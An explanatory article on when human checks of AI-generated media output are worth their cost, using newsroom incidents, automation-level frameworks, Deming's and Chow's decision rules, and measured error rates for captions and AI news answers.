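# When AI can be left unchecked in media and creative production

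## Kinds of human control over automated media production

Media companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe interviews, caption and translate programmes, generate images, summarise news and write whole articles and advertisements. For each task, they have to decide whether a person will check the result before it reaches the audience. They often decide differently for tasks that use much the same software, and they can have good reasons for doing so.

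After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the newsrooms ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained unreleased material from the state's investigation, including hundreds of hours of audio and video that nobody had organised or clearly labelled. The reporters used open-source AI software to transcribe it. A transcript like this, which readers never see, can have a wrong word every few lines and still lead a reporter to the right minute of the right recording. The reporter then listens to the recording to hear what the speaker said.

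An automatic news alert about a named person is a very different task. In December 2024, an Apple feature that condensed notifications from news apps sent some readers a short, false alert that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The alert appeared next to the BBC's logo, though the BBC had not written it. A reader who glanced at it had no recording to go back to. The BBC complained that month, and in January Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps, as the BBC reported in *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

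If the software garbles a name in the transcript, a search for that name will miss the passage, and nobody will notice that it is missing from the results.

British journalists seem to have started with tasks like transcription. In a Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism survey of about a thousand of them, 49% used AI for transcription or captioning at least monthly, 33% for translation and 22% for story research. Fewer used it for fact-checking (12%) or first drafts (10%), according to the University of Oxford's *Most UK journalists perceive AI threat new RISJ research reveals*. The survey ran from August to November 2024, so the percentages are old. Their order fits the idea that journalists first hand over tasks where mistakes do little harm, but it would look the same if transcription software had been good for longer.

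### One video from planning to distribution

Suppose a small company makes an hour-long documentary about a flood. AI can now do some of the work at every stage.

During planning, the director uses an image generator for mood boards and concept sketches. Cartoon Brew reported that Netflix, in its guidance for production partners, treats these as low-risk uses that may need little oversight, provided they don't rely on copyrighted material or personal data.

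During production, generated images may start to appear on screen. Netflix Japan used AI-generated backgrounds in the short film *Dog and Boy* in 2023, citing a labour shortage in the anime industry. Netflix has since used generative AI to make a finished shot of a collapsing building ten times faster than usual, according to Kidscreen's *Netflix releases guidelines for using generative AI in content production* (2025). The flood documentary might use the same technique to show a dam failure that no one filmed.

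In editing, software transcribes the interviews, logs and tags the shots, and lets the editor search the footage. Broadcasters in a trade-press discussion, Newscast Studio's *How AI is finding a place in everyday media workflows*, described this repetitive work as the place where AI helps most consistently, though a vendor hosts the piece and it may be too favorable. *Speech-to-Text for Broadcasters, From Research to Implementation*, by Haynes, Norton and colleagues, describes a system that predates the current models, which the BBC built so that staff could find material in minutes rather than hours. Search has since moved beyond speech. Reporters at The New York Times can search images and videos by meaning, and have searched some 200,000 of them from the US Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein.

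Before distribution, the documentary needs captions and perhaps subtitles or a dubbed track in other languages. It also needs a title, a description and tags to help viewers find it. AI can produce all of these, as well as the release-day notification. The film then goes into an archive, where software may describe it again for future researchers. According to ProQuest (2026), the Vanderbilt Television News Archive cleared large backlogs by replacing its labor-intensive written abstracts with automatic transcripts.

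Few people outside the company will see a mistake in the mood board. A mistake in the notification reaches the public at once.

### Three kinds of release

*Check before release* means that a person examines each item and can reject it before it reaches the audience. People often call this keeping a "human in the loop". The Wall Street Journal uses AI to summarise articles, translate some of them and power audio versions, and its stated policy is that a journalist reviews work with AI inputs before publication. Tobitt (2026) quotes the policy in *AI in journalism*, a running list of newsroom AI failures for the trade publication Press Gazette.

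A case on the same list shows that human checks can miss things. The Express Desk at the American news site Cleveland.com says its work is AI-assisted and that staff review and edit it. In September 2026, reporter Kaitlin Durbin complained that a story had appeared under her byline while she was on her honeymoon, and that she had not written or reviewed any of it. The site now credits the story to the Express Desk.

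In *monitored release*, also known as "human on the loop", items go out automatically while a person watches and can stop the system. In live captioning, for example, speech recognition turns a presenter's words into text within seconds. Nobody has time to approve each line, but an operator can watch the captions and cut them off when they go wrong. This spares viewers further errors, but they will already have seen the first one. Editors overseeing automatic text commentary on live events face the same time pressure. The BBC plans to label its AI live text commentaries, according to the broadcasting trade site IBC, which also quotes a BBC executive as saying that faster work with AI "does not remove the need for human oversight".

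*Unchecked release* means that no person checks items before they reach the audience or monitors them as they go out. Apple's news summaries are an example. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, understood that a small model on the phone generated each summary. If so, no editor at Apple or the BBC could have read the Mangione alert before it appeared.

A release that no person checks may still go through automatic checks. In February 2026, Google sent out a news notification that contained a racial slur. Futurism's *Google Apologizes for Sending the Worst Push Notification You Can Possibly Imagine* reported the company's explanation that no AI was involved, that its software had recognised a euphemism on several web pages and inserted the slur, and that its safety filters had failed to trigger. A person reading the notification before it went out would almost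 certainly have stopped it.

Some products are hard to check before release. In December 2025 the Washington Post introduced personalised AI podcasts that summarised its stories, and according to Futurism they immediately included invented and misattributed quotations. An editor can't listen to a different podcast for every subscriber before it goes out. Apple faced the same difficulty when it restored news summaries in iOS 26 in 2025. It seems to have improved the underlying models, and it added a footer that marks each summary as AI-generated, 9to5Mac reported. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes a red notice warning users that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines". The summaries are still released unchecked, and Apple leaves readers to catch the remaining errors.

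### Automating one stage and checking a later one

A person can check a different step from the one the AI performed. In another investigation, ProPublica had an AI system search a set of documents for cases related to sexual misconduct, with confirmed cases and keywords as a guide. Two reporters then reviewed each result and used licensing records to confirm that the system had categorised it correctly, just before an error could become a public accusation.

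This arrangement handles false alarms well but does nothing about misses. The reporters reviewed what the system had flagged, so they would have missed any genuine case it passed over unless somebody also sampled the rejected documents. That may be acceptable for an investigation, since the reporters would probably have read far fewer documents otherwise, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that they had found every case.

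Netflix also varies its checks by production stage. Its guidance sets five conditions. One is that the generated material is temporary and won't be part of the final deliverables, and the others cover copyright, the security and reuse of production data, and performers' consent. A partner who meets all five may only need to inform Netflix. Answering "no" or "unsure" to any of them means the partner has to ask for more guidance and may need written approval, according to TV Tech's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*. So a generated street scene can be used in a storyboard with little oversight, but may need approval to appear in the finished film.

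Problems can arise when material moves from one stage to another without a new decision about whether it needs checking. The flood documentary's transcript was good enough for finding footage, but if an assistant exports the same file as captions, a few hundred mistakes that didn't matter in the search will be published.

### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers worked on these distinctions long before newsrooms needed them. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance, and set out ten levels of automation. The levels range from the person doing the whole job to the computer deciding whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

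Levels 5 to 7 of the scale matter most for publishing. At level 5, which corresponds to check before release, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it selects an action and gives the person enough notice to stop it. At level 7, it acts and reports afterwards. Monitored release falls between levels 6 and 7, because an operator can stop the next caption but can stop the current one only if the broadcaster has built in a delay.

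A single scale of automation works better for one decision than for a production with dozens of steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

A 2024 New York Times investigation used leaked recordings of an election group's meetings. *How The New York Times is using generative AI*, in Ars Technica, puts their length at more than 400 hours, while *Inside The New York Times' AI newsroom strategy*, in Digiday, puts it at 500. AI tools transcribed five million words, which made the recordings searchable. Keyword searches were little use because the speakers did not explicitly say they planned to spread misinformation, so the tools also searched for passages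 by meaning. The tools therefore handled the gathering and much of the analysis, while journalists decided what the passages amounted to and handled publication. In Apple's alerts, software performed all four functions, from reading the original notification to displaying the new one.

Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it. An editor who once wrote ten summaries a day and now approves two hundred has a new job with its own kinds of failure. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

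### Trust and reliance

Even when a newsroom requires a check, the editor may approve an item after only a glance. Trust partly explains this. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is the behavior that follows.

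People's reliance on a tool can differ from their trust in it because reliance also depends on workload, time and confidence in their own skill. A night editor may distrust the summarising tool but release everything it produces because forty alerts are waiting, while a producer may trust it completely and still check every line because a contract requires it. Managers therefore can't infer trust from behaviour alone, and making staff more sceptical may change very little if they have no time to act on their doubts.

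Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. People can also trust some functions of a system more than others. An editor might accept the ordinary words of a transcript but replay the recording to check every name and number, which is probably wiser than relying on a general opinion of the software.

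Other researchers define trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to what someone else does. *Trust Us*, a later conference paper, connects this to Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude by proposing that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. On this account, an editor can think equally well of the software in both tasks but leave the search transcript unchecked and insist on reading every alert.

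### Error tolerance, cost and the ability to intervene

Perceived risk can differ from actual risk, which depends on three factors. *Error tolerance* is the number and severity of errors that a task can contain and still serve its purpose. It is high for a search transcript and close to zero for a one-line alert, where the error may be the whole message. The *cost of mistakes* includes money, the work of correction, harm to the people concerned and damage to the outlet's reputation. The *ability to intervene* is whether somebody can stop, correct or withdraw an item in time, and how many people it will have reached by then. A publisher can correct a web page within minutes of noticing a mistake, but it can't do much about a notification that people have already read.

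None of the three factors alone determines whether a check is worthwhile. Frequent errors may be tolerable if each causes almost no loss, and a rare error can justify a check if the loss is large enough. The decision therefore depends partly on whether the loss a check prevents outweighs the resources it requires.

Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, produced a similar list after a workshop of academics, companies and regulators. In their view, an organisation can delegate more when errors are reversible, the stakes are bounded, and a qualified person can inspect the output and identify a failure. The first two conditions are close to the ability to intervene and the cost of mistakes. The last, which they call verifiability, is different from error tolerance. A subtitle track may have to be accurate, but if nobody in the organisation reads its language, nobody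 there can verify it, and an approval step adds no protection.

Their framework comes from discussion, and they offer no data on how well it predicts good decisions. But they are surely right that oversight is meaningful only when the reviewer has the competence, time, information and authority to override the system. For example, a junior producer provides little oversight if they can approve alerts at night but have to wake someone up to block one.

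## Calculating whether a check is worth its cost

A publisher can decide whether to check items by estimating the cost per item with and without checking. Suppose AI software writes news items of one kind, and a share p of them contain an error that matters. Each error that reaches the audience costs L on average, counting corrections, complaints, legal claims and harm to the people concerned. If nobody checks the items, errors cost an average of pL per item.

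A check costs c per item, mostly in an editor's time. The editor notices a share d of the faulty items and spends r on repairing each one. The other faulty items get through and cost L, as they would have without the check. The expected cost per item is therefore

c + p(dr + (1 − d)L)

This is less than pL, so the check pays for itself, when

c < pd(L − r)

Here pd is the chance that an item is faulty and the editor notices, and L − r is what the publisher saves when that happens. Equivalently, a check is worth its cost when the loss L is greater than r + c/(pd).

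### A match report and a crime report

Suppose the software makes an error that matters in 2% of items, an editor notices 70% of those errors, a check costs £3 and a repair costs £2. Checking is then worth its cost if a missed error would cost more than £2 + £3/(0.02 × 0.7), or about £216. Real error and catch rates vary a great deal between tasks.

| Item | Loss per error | Cost per item, unchecked | Cost per item, checked |
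|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | £20 | £0.40 | £3.15 |
| Summary of a company's results | £150 | £3.00 | £3.93 |
| Crime report | £20,000 | £400 | £123 |

An error in a report on an amateur football match might lead to a correction and an annoyed goalscorer. If each error costs £20, the publisher should leave these reports unchecked, even though one in fifty will be wrong. A better editor wouldn't change this, because catching every error would save only 36p per report.

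A crime report that names a suspect is clearly worth checking, because an editor who caught only one in a hundred faulty reports would still save more than the £3 the check costs. But £120 of the £123 in the table is expected loss from errors the editor misses. The formula only compares AI with a check to AI without one, so a check can appear worthwhile even for work the publisher shouldn't have automated at all.

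To decide that, the publisher also needs to know what it costs to have a reporter write the story. If the reporter costs £80 and lets through a comparable error once in every 1,000 stories, the total is £100 and the reporter is cheaper than the checked AI. At one error in every 400 stories, the total is £130 and the checked AI is cheaper. A publisher probably can't measure its reporters' error rate precisely enough to know which case applies.

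A second editor would cut the expected loss from £120 to £36 for another £3, but only if they caught 70% of the errors the first one missed. Rereading the draft is unlikely to achieve that, because errors that get past one careful reader tend to be plausible. To spot an invented detail, either editor would have to go back to the court record or ring the police, which is most of the work of reporting the story. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI in regulated firms, similarly argues that a tool is worth using even with full review where checking costs much less than producing, as when software extracts fields from documents, but not where checking costs nearly as much as making the judgement.

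### Checking time and checking quality

The formula treats c and d as fixed, but both depend on how the editor works. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers as a bottleneck, so time spent on one draft delays every draft behind it. In that model, the risk needed to justify reviewing a draft is higher when reviewers are busy and lower when published errors cost more. A check that costs £3 on a quiet afternoon may cost £10 on election night if the publisher includes the cost of delaying other stories.

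The catch rate depends on how long the editor looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of having missed a fault shrinks exponentially with time. In one worked example, a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if missed. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that rate, a checker who knows the error rate should keep looking until only 0.85% of the drafts getting through are faulty.

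If the AI improves from 10% faulty drafts to 2%, the ideal checker spends less time on each draft and lets through exactly as many errors as before. Published errors fall only when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, but it is a reason not to expect better software to reduce published errors while people are still adjusting their effort to it.

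Checkers can also introduce errors into items that were right. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) compared two AI models as reviewers of answers drafted by a third. One corrected 98 errors but made 122 correct answers wrong, so the answers were worse after its review. The other corrected 93 and made 66 wrong. Human editors may do better, but when 98% of items are already right, there are many more chances to spoil an item than to fix one. With the illustrative numbers above, an editor who introduced an error into 1.4% of the good items would add as many errors as they removed.

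### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced this decision long before publishers did. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised Japanese manufacturers from 1950, proposed a rule for deciding whether to inspect parts from a supplier. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that the manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The manufacturer should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and none if it is below.

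This is the publisher's formula with an inspector who never misses anything. It leads to inspecting every part or none because all the parts look the same before inspection. If inspecting one part saves money on average, so does inspecting the next, and a manufacturer who inspects only half of them loses half the saving.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test an integrated circuit and $30 to repair a television with a bad one, so testing would pay if more than 1% of circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 on each television, which had 60 circuits. A department store, by contrast, needed to check every transaction even though only one in a thousand was wrong, because a check cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500.

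Papadakis, an inspection engineer who tested the rule against manufacturing cases, notes that it assumes someone monitors the process continuously and no batches were made while the process was out of control. SPC for Excel adds that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the process is stable. An AI process can lose that stability overnight if the software's supplier changes the model or a data feed changes format, so a publisher that releases match reports unchecked should still read a few of them every week.

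Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they no longer had to inspect every item, but in several of Papadakis's cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, also doubted that anyone could know all the numbers, telling a conference in New Delhi that "no one can calculate the cost of a defective item" once it is on the market. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of the all-or-none rule but objects that damage to a company's reputation dominates the cost of a defect and is hard to quantify. For a publisher, this matters most when L is close to £216. The match report is so far below that figure and the crime report so far above it that an estimate of L could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing either decision. The company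 summary, at £150, is close enough that a much smaller error could change the decision.

The same speech contains a warning against treating the calculation as final. In one factory, the calculated best workload was 60 items a day per inspector, which would have required more inspectors than the company could find or house. The statistician instead suggested better controls for supervision and changes to some of the physical conditions. After a trial period, new calculations showed that the best workload had tripled. A newsroom could similarly have its software link every claim in a draft to the source document, so that an editor can check faster and catch more.

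### Chow's reject rule

Deming's rule applies to a whole stream of items, but a publisher may have some idea which items are likely to be wrong. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and could decline to read an unclear one. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest overall risk. In 1970 Chow set out the general trade-off between errors and rejections. Under the resulting rule, a publisher refers an item to a person when its estimated probability of error exceeds c/L, the cost of a check divided by the loss from an error. Allowing for imperfect editors and the cost of repairs raises the threshold to c/(d(L − r)), where d is the probability that an editor catches an error and r is the cost of repairing it.

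For the company summaries, that threshold is 2.9%. On average, 2% of them are wrong, so under Deming's rule editors would check none. But suppose the software can pick out a risky tenth of the summaries, perhaps those of companies that restated last year's figures. If 11% of these are wrong and 1% of the others are, the expected cost per summary is £2.16 when editors check only the risky tenth, compared with £3.00 when they check none and £3.93 when they check all.

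This saving depends on how accurate the software's estimates are. If the software reports a 1% chance of error for a summary whose real chance is 11%, no editor will see it. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people usually lack in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. Language models' estimates tend to let errors go unchecked because, according to *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), the models generally overstate their confidence when asked how sure they are.

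The estimates only have to be accurate near the point where a check becomes worth its cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a system choosing between two labels, where a referral costs a fifth as much as an error. The system should choose a label if it is more than 80% likely to be right, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. But when errors are very costly, the threshold falls where estimates are hardest to make. For the crime report, the threshold is about a 0.02% chance of error, so the software would have to distinguish a story with a one in 10,000 chance of error from one with a one in 1,000 chance. I would be surprised if a model's stated confidence could do that.

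Publishers can partly correct a model's overconfidence by comparing its stated confidence with how often it was right. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions. It rescales the model's confidence on one set of questions, then chooses a threshold below which a person answers instead, with a statistical guarantee limiting errors above it. A news story has no answer key, so a newsroom would first have to pay people to check many stories thoroughly.

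### Repeated faults

Both rules use averages, which don't show how errors are grouped. Suppose the software writes reports on 10,000 amateur matches in one weekend. If each report has its own 2% chance of an error, about 200 will be wrong and the loss will be close to £4,000. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that the results feed has swapped the home and away teams, making every report wrong. The expected loss is still £4,000, but it now comes from a 2% chance of losing £200,000.

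The formula implies that the reports aren't worth checking at £3 each in either case. That is wrong when the reports share a fault, because each check reveals something about all the others. An editor who reads just one report before release has a 70% chance of noticing the swap if it is there. Even if repairing each report costs £2, that one check saves about £2,500 on average. Reading ten would make it almost certain that any swap is noticed. The best policy is then to check a handful, which Deming's rule never recommends.

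The publisher has to hold the whole batch until the editor has read the sample, because otherwise the check will only limit the damage. A sample of ten also does very little to catch scattered errors, since it would usually contain none of the 200.

### Rare and very large losses

An average loss can also hide a rare but very expensive error. Suppose most errors in match reports cost £20, but one in 200 falsely states that a player failed a drugs test and costs £50,000. Such an error would appear in only one report in 10,000, but it would raise the average loss per error to about £270, above the £216 threshold, so every match report would be worth checking. A publisher might release 5,000 reports without ever seeing one.

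*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) addresses a similar problem in software that reads invoices and bank statements. A standard accuracy score counts a misread letter in a paragraph much like a misplaced digit that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar proposes separate limits on critical errors, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset them. A publisher could set such a limit on false accusations and refuse to automate any task that exceeded it, even if its average error did little harm.

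Some losses are too large to average out over many items. A one in 100,000 chance of a £10 million judgment adds only £100 to the expected cost of an item. A large publisher might accept that risk, but a single such judgment would bankrupt a small one, which could reasonably pay far more than £100 per item to avoid it.

Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on whose losses the publisher counts. If a wrongly named suspect bears £19,800 of the £20,000 loss and the publisher bears £200, a publisher that counts only its own losses will find it cheaper to leave crime reports unchecked.

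### Unknown error rates

A publisher has to estimate p from items that somebody has already checked, and finding no errors in them is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it seems. Lijo's rule of thumb is that a publisher needs to audit about 3/r items, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below r. The match reports are worth leaving unchecked as long as fewer than 24% are wrong, which takes about a dozen error-free audits to establish. The company summaries need about a hundred, and the crime reports would need about 14,000.

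Software that makes errors in 2% of company summaries is good enough to go unchecked, but it would pass a test requiring a hundred error-free audits only about one time in eight. The audits also become much less useful when the supplier replaces the model.

Lijo tested the effect of a wrong estimate of p by using AI models to draft and review financial briefs based on company filings. The reviewing model could look up figures at a stated three minutes each, and a missed error wasted ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. Given the true rate, the reviewer usually checked nothing at 2% and always checked everything from 10% upwards. But when 30% of drafts were faulty and Lijo told it 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

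The experiment shows how much damage one wrong number can do when the reviewer applies the rule faithfully. It tested a single AI model following costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't show how a human editor would behave. The results also support dropping the check, because the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. That puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, well below the 4.5% at which checking would be worthwhile.

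### Supervision that changes as errors occur

So far p has stayed constant from one item to the next. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents whose errors come in clusters. In one of their examples, a coding agent tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained the step. An agent that works from its own earlier output can make new mistakes based on old ones.

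They represent this with a Hawkes process, the kind of model that seismologists use for aftershocks. The error rate at any moment is a baseline plus a contribution from each past error, and those contributions fade with time:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − s)

Here μ is the baseline, s is the time of a past error, and φ is how much that error still adds to the risk. Suppose 1% of company summaries are normally wrong, an error adds eight percentage points to the risk, and this extra risk halves every hour. After an error, the risk stays above the 2.9% threshold for a little over two hours. An editor should check every summary during that time and then stop, unless another error turns up.

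In the full model, a supervisor moves between letting the AI work alone and directing the work with the AI's help, and while in charge also decides how hard to check. Checking is worth more than the error it catches because it also makes knock-on errors less likely. Each handover has a cost, which discourages the supervisor from switching back and forth. The model also penalises squared losses, which is one way to represent a publisher's fear of a single ruinous error. One loss of £20,000 then counts a thousand times as much as a thousand losses of £20 combined.

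Yan and colleagues first tested whether past errors help predict later ones. They found that past errors did so in both 78 recorded coding sessions and about 9,000 decisions by agents on multi-step tasks. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and the error labels for the coding sessions are provisional.

They then trained a supervising policy in a simulation where higher scores are better. Starting with the AI in control, the policy scored −93.6, against −98.1 for leaving the AI alone throughout. Starting with the human in control, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for permanent human control. A version without the fading record of past errors scored −97.2 from the human start, which was worse than permanent human control. The share of time the human was in charge depended heavily on how strongly errors triggered other errors. From an AI start, it was 0.9% when this effect was half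 as strong as in the main simulation, and 73.6% when it was one and a half times as strong.

The simulation assumes that supervision works as described, so these scores can't show that it would work in a newsroom. The model also fits some media tasks better than others. Live text commentary that builds on its earlier entries could easily repeat a wrong goalscorer for the rest of a match, but software that writes each match report from fresh data wouldn't carry over earlier mistakes. Finally, the model assumes that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. A newsroom that hears about an error from a reader the next morning would start checking after most of the cluster of errors had been published.

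## How often the systems err, and how much error a task can bear

The cost calculation needs an error rate, and measuring one requires first deciding what counts as an error. Live subtitling has an unusually exact definition of error because regulators judge subtitles by their accuracy.

### Scoring live subtitles

The simplest measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. A guide from the University of Melbourne points out that the rate gives every error the same weight, whatever its effect on understanding, and can exceed 100% if the software inserts enough extra words. The rate also penalises a subtitler who shortens a rambling sentence without losing the meaning. Romero-Fresco and Martinez (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Live Subtitling*, wanted a model that would accept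 edited subtitles if they were still accurate.

Their NER model calculates accuracy as

(N − E − R)/N × 100

Here N is the number of words in the subtitles, E is the total for editing errors, such as leaving out part of a sentence, and R is the total for recognition errors, where the software transcribes speech incorrectly. The model was designed for respeaking, in which a person repeats a programme's speech clearly into speech-recognition software, so either the person or the software can introduce errors. In fully automatic captions, nearly all the errors are recognition errors.

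Live caption scoring deducts more for errors that mislead viewers more. *Accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno, 2023) defines a minor error (weighted 0.25) as one that doesn't affect comprehension, a standard error (0.5) as one that causes confusion or omits something the viewer needs, and a serious error (1) as one that introduces a credible but wrong meaning. In an example from *The Best Accuracy Measurement for Captions Yet*, by the captioning company AI-Media, a captioner loses half a point for missing the words "Donald Trump is now the new leader" and a full point for changing "now" to "not". Viewers may notice the missing sentence, but the altered one doesn't look wrong.

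If 1,000 words of captions contain 24 minor errors, 12 standard errors and 3 serious ones, the model deducts 6, 6 and 3 points respectively. The score is (1,000 − 15)/1,000 × 100, or 98.5%. That is above the usual threshold of 98%, which AI-Media says the British and Canadian regulators use. GALMA, a research group at the University of Vigo, says that regulators, broadcasters or subtitling companies use the model in eight countries, including Australia, Germany and Spain.

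The 98% threshold allows 20 points of error in every 1,000 words, which could be 20 serious errors. At 150 words a minute, captions could pass with a believable false statement every 20 seconds, or 180 in an hour-long programme. Real captions are unlikely to be this bad, because most of their errors are less severe, but a score of 98% doesn't rule it out. A broadcaster deciding whether anyone needs to monitor the captions should therefore ask for the number of serious errors as well as the percentage.

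Automatic captions can now reach 98% accuracy on some material. In tests published in 2024 and 2025, one system reached that level on videos with a single speaker, while others fell short on a British talk show and a film dubbed into Italian. Accuracy may be lower still in smaller languages. *Speech-to-text Recognition for the Creation of Subtitles in Basque* reports 94.63% accuracy, or 96.09% without punctuation errors, on 97 minutes of recordings from a regional channel. Those recordings date from May 2022, and current software should do better. But the weaknesses included proper nouns and telling speakers apart, and in news the most serious errors are often wrong names and misattributed quotations.

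### Scoring translation and dubbing

Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker adapted the NER formula to live subtitles in another language by counting translation errors instead of editing errors. For written translation, companies and researchers often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A reviewer marks each error, records its type and severity, and adds up penalty points. Commonly, a minor error adds 1 point, a major one that distorts the meaning adds 5, and a critical one that could cause harm or make the text unusable adds 25.

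The two scales can rank the same texts very differently. Each row below describes 1,000 words that score exactly 98% under NER.

| Errors in 1,000 words | NER score | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80 minor | 98% | 80 |
| 20 serious, if MQM counts them as major | 98% | 100 |
| 20 serious, if MQM counts them as critical | 98% | 500 |

A serious error counts four times as much as a minor one under NER. A major error counts five times as much as a minor one under MQM, which is similar, but a critical error counts 25 times as much. Most of the difference between the two systems therefore depends on which errors the reviewer calls critical. A mistranslated joke and a mistranslated evacuation order could both be serious under NER, but only the evacuation order would clearly be critical under MQM. A company that buys translations can also set a separate rule that one critical error fails the whole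 text, as Lonkar proposed for financial documents.

Neither scale fits dubbing well, because a dubbed line can have every word right and still sound bored or be in the wrong character's voice. Dubbing also has no threshold as widely accepted as the 98% for live captions. It combines several automatic steps, each working from the previous one's output. If, for illustration, the software transcribes 98% of lines correctly, translates 95% correctly, and voices and times 97% correctly, and the faults are independent, only about 90% of the finished lines have no faults. A producer therefore shouldn't judge an automatic dub by the accuracy of its transcription. A misheard word also becomes harder to notice, because the translation turns it into a sensible sentence and the synthetic voice reads it fluently.

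### Error rates in AI news answers

One of the largest tests of AI assistants on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In it, 22 public media organisations in 18 countries put the same 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use the organisations' own reporting where possible. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

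The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least one issue of any severity in 81%. The most common significant issues were with sourcing (31% of answers), such as a claim that the cited page didn't support, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

Which of these rates to use as the error rate p in the cost formula depends on what the answer is for. Someone who publishes answers with links needs the links to support the answers. A reporter who uses an assistant to find documents will open them anyway, so a bad citation wastes a minute. A newsroom that gives the software an article to summarise should probably start from the 20% error rate for accuracy and expect fewer errors, because the assistants in the study had to find their own material.

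The overall figure also doesn't match the rate for any of the four assistants. The EBU found significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers, mostly because of sourcing, and in 30% to 37% of the answers from each of the others. The reviewers worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for audiences, which may have made them strict, but the assistants' names were hidden, which should have kept them from favouring one over another. Among answers rated by the BBC alone, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

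Companies have since replaced the models behind these assistants, but the EBU still cited the figures in July 2026 when it called for rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). In a more recent study, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok over 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). This is well above the EBU's 20%, but it doesn't show that the assistants got worse, because Forum AI counted any factual error and the figure covers only elections, a difficult subject.

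*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion. The study used a language model to split each summary into sentences and compare them with the source article. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences.

A publisher, however, releases whole summaries. If each sentence in a five-sentence summary has an independent 82.8% chance of being supported, 39% of summaries will be fully supported. The real share is probably higher, because unsupported sentences tend to cluster in the same summaries. Some of those sentences may also be true, since the study counted correct background that wasn't in the article as unverifiable. Still, if 17% of sentences are unsupported, a third or more of the summaries could easily have a problem. A publisher who put 17% into the cost formula would be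 using the rate per sentence instead of the rate per summary.

A test's design can affect the result as much as the software does. *NewsBench* (2026) scores the quality of the sources that AI news answers cite, but excludes answers with no sources from that score. The EBU counted a missing source as a significant issue. An assistant that rarely cited anything could therefore do well on the *NewsBench* source score and badly in the EBU's test.

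### How often models guess

When a model lacks the answer to a question, it can decline to answer or make one up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with 3,000 factual questions. The models respond to each question once, without looking anything up, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

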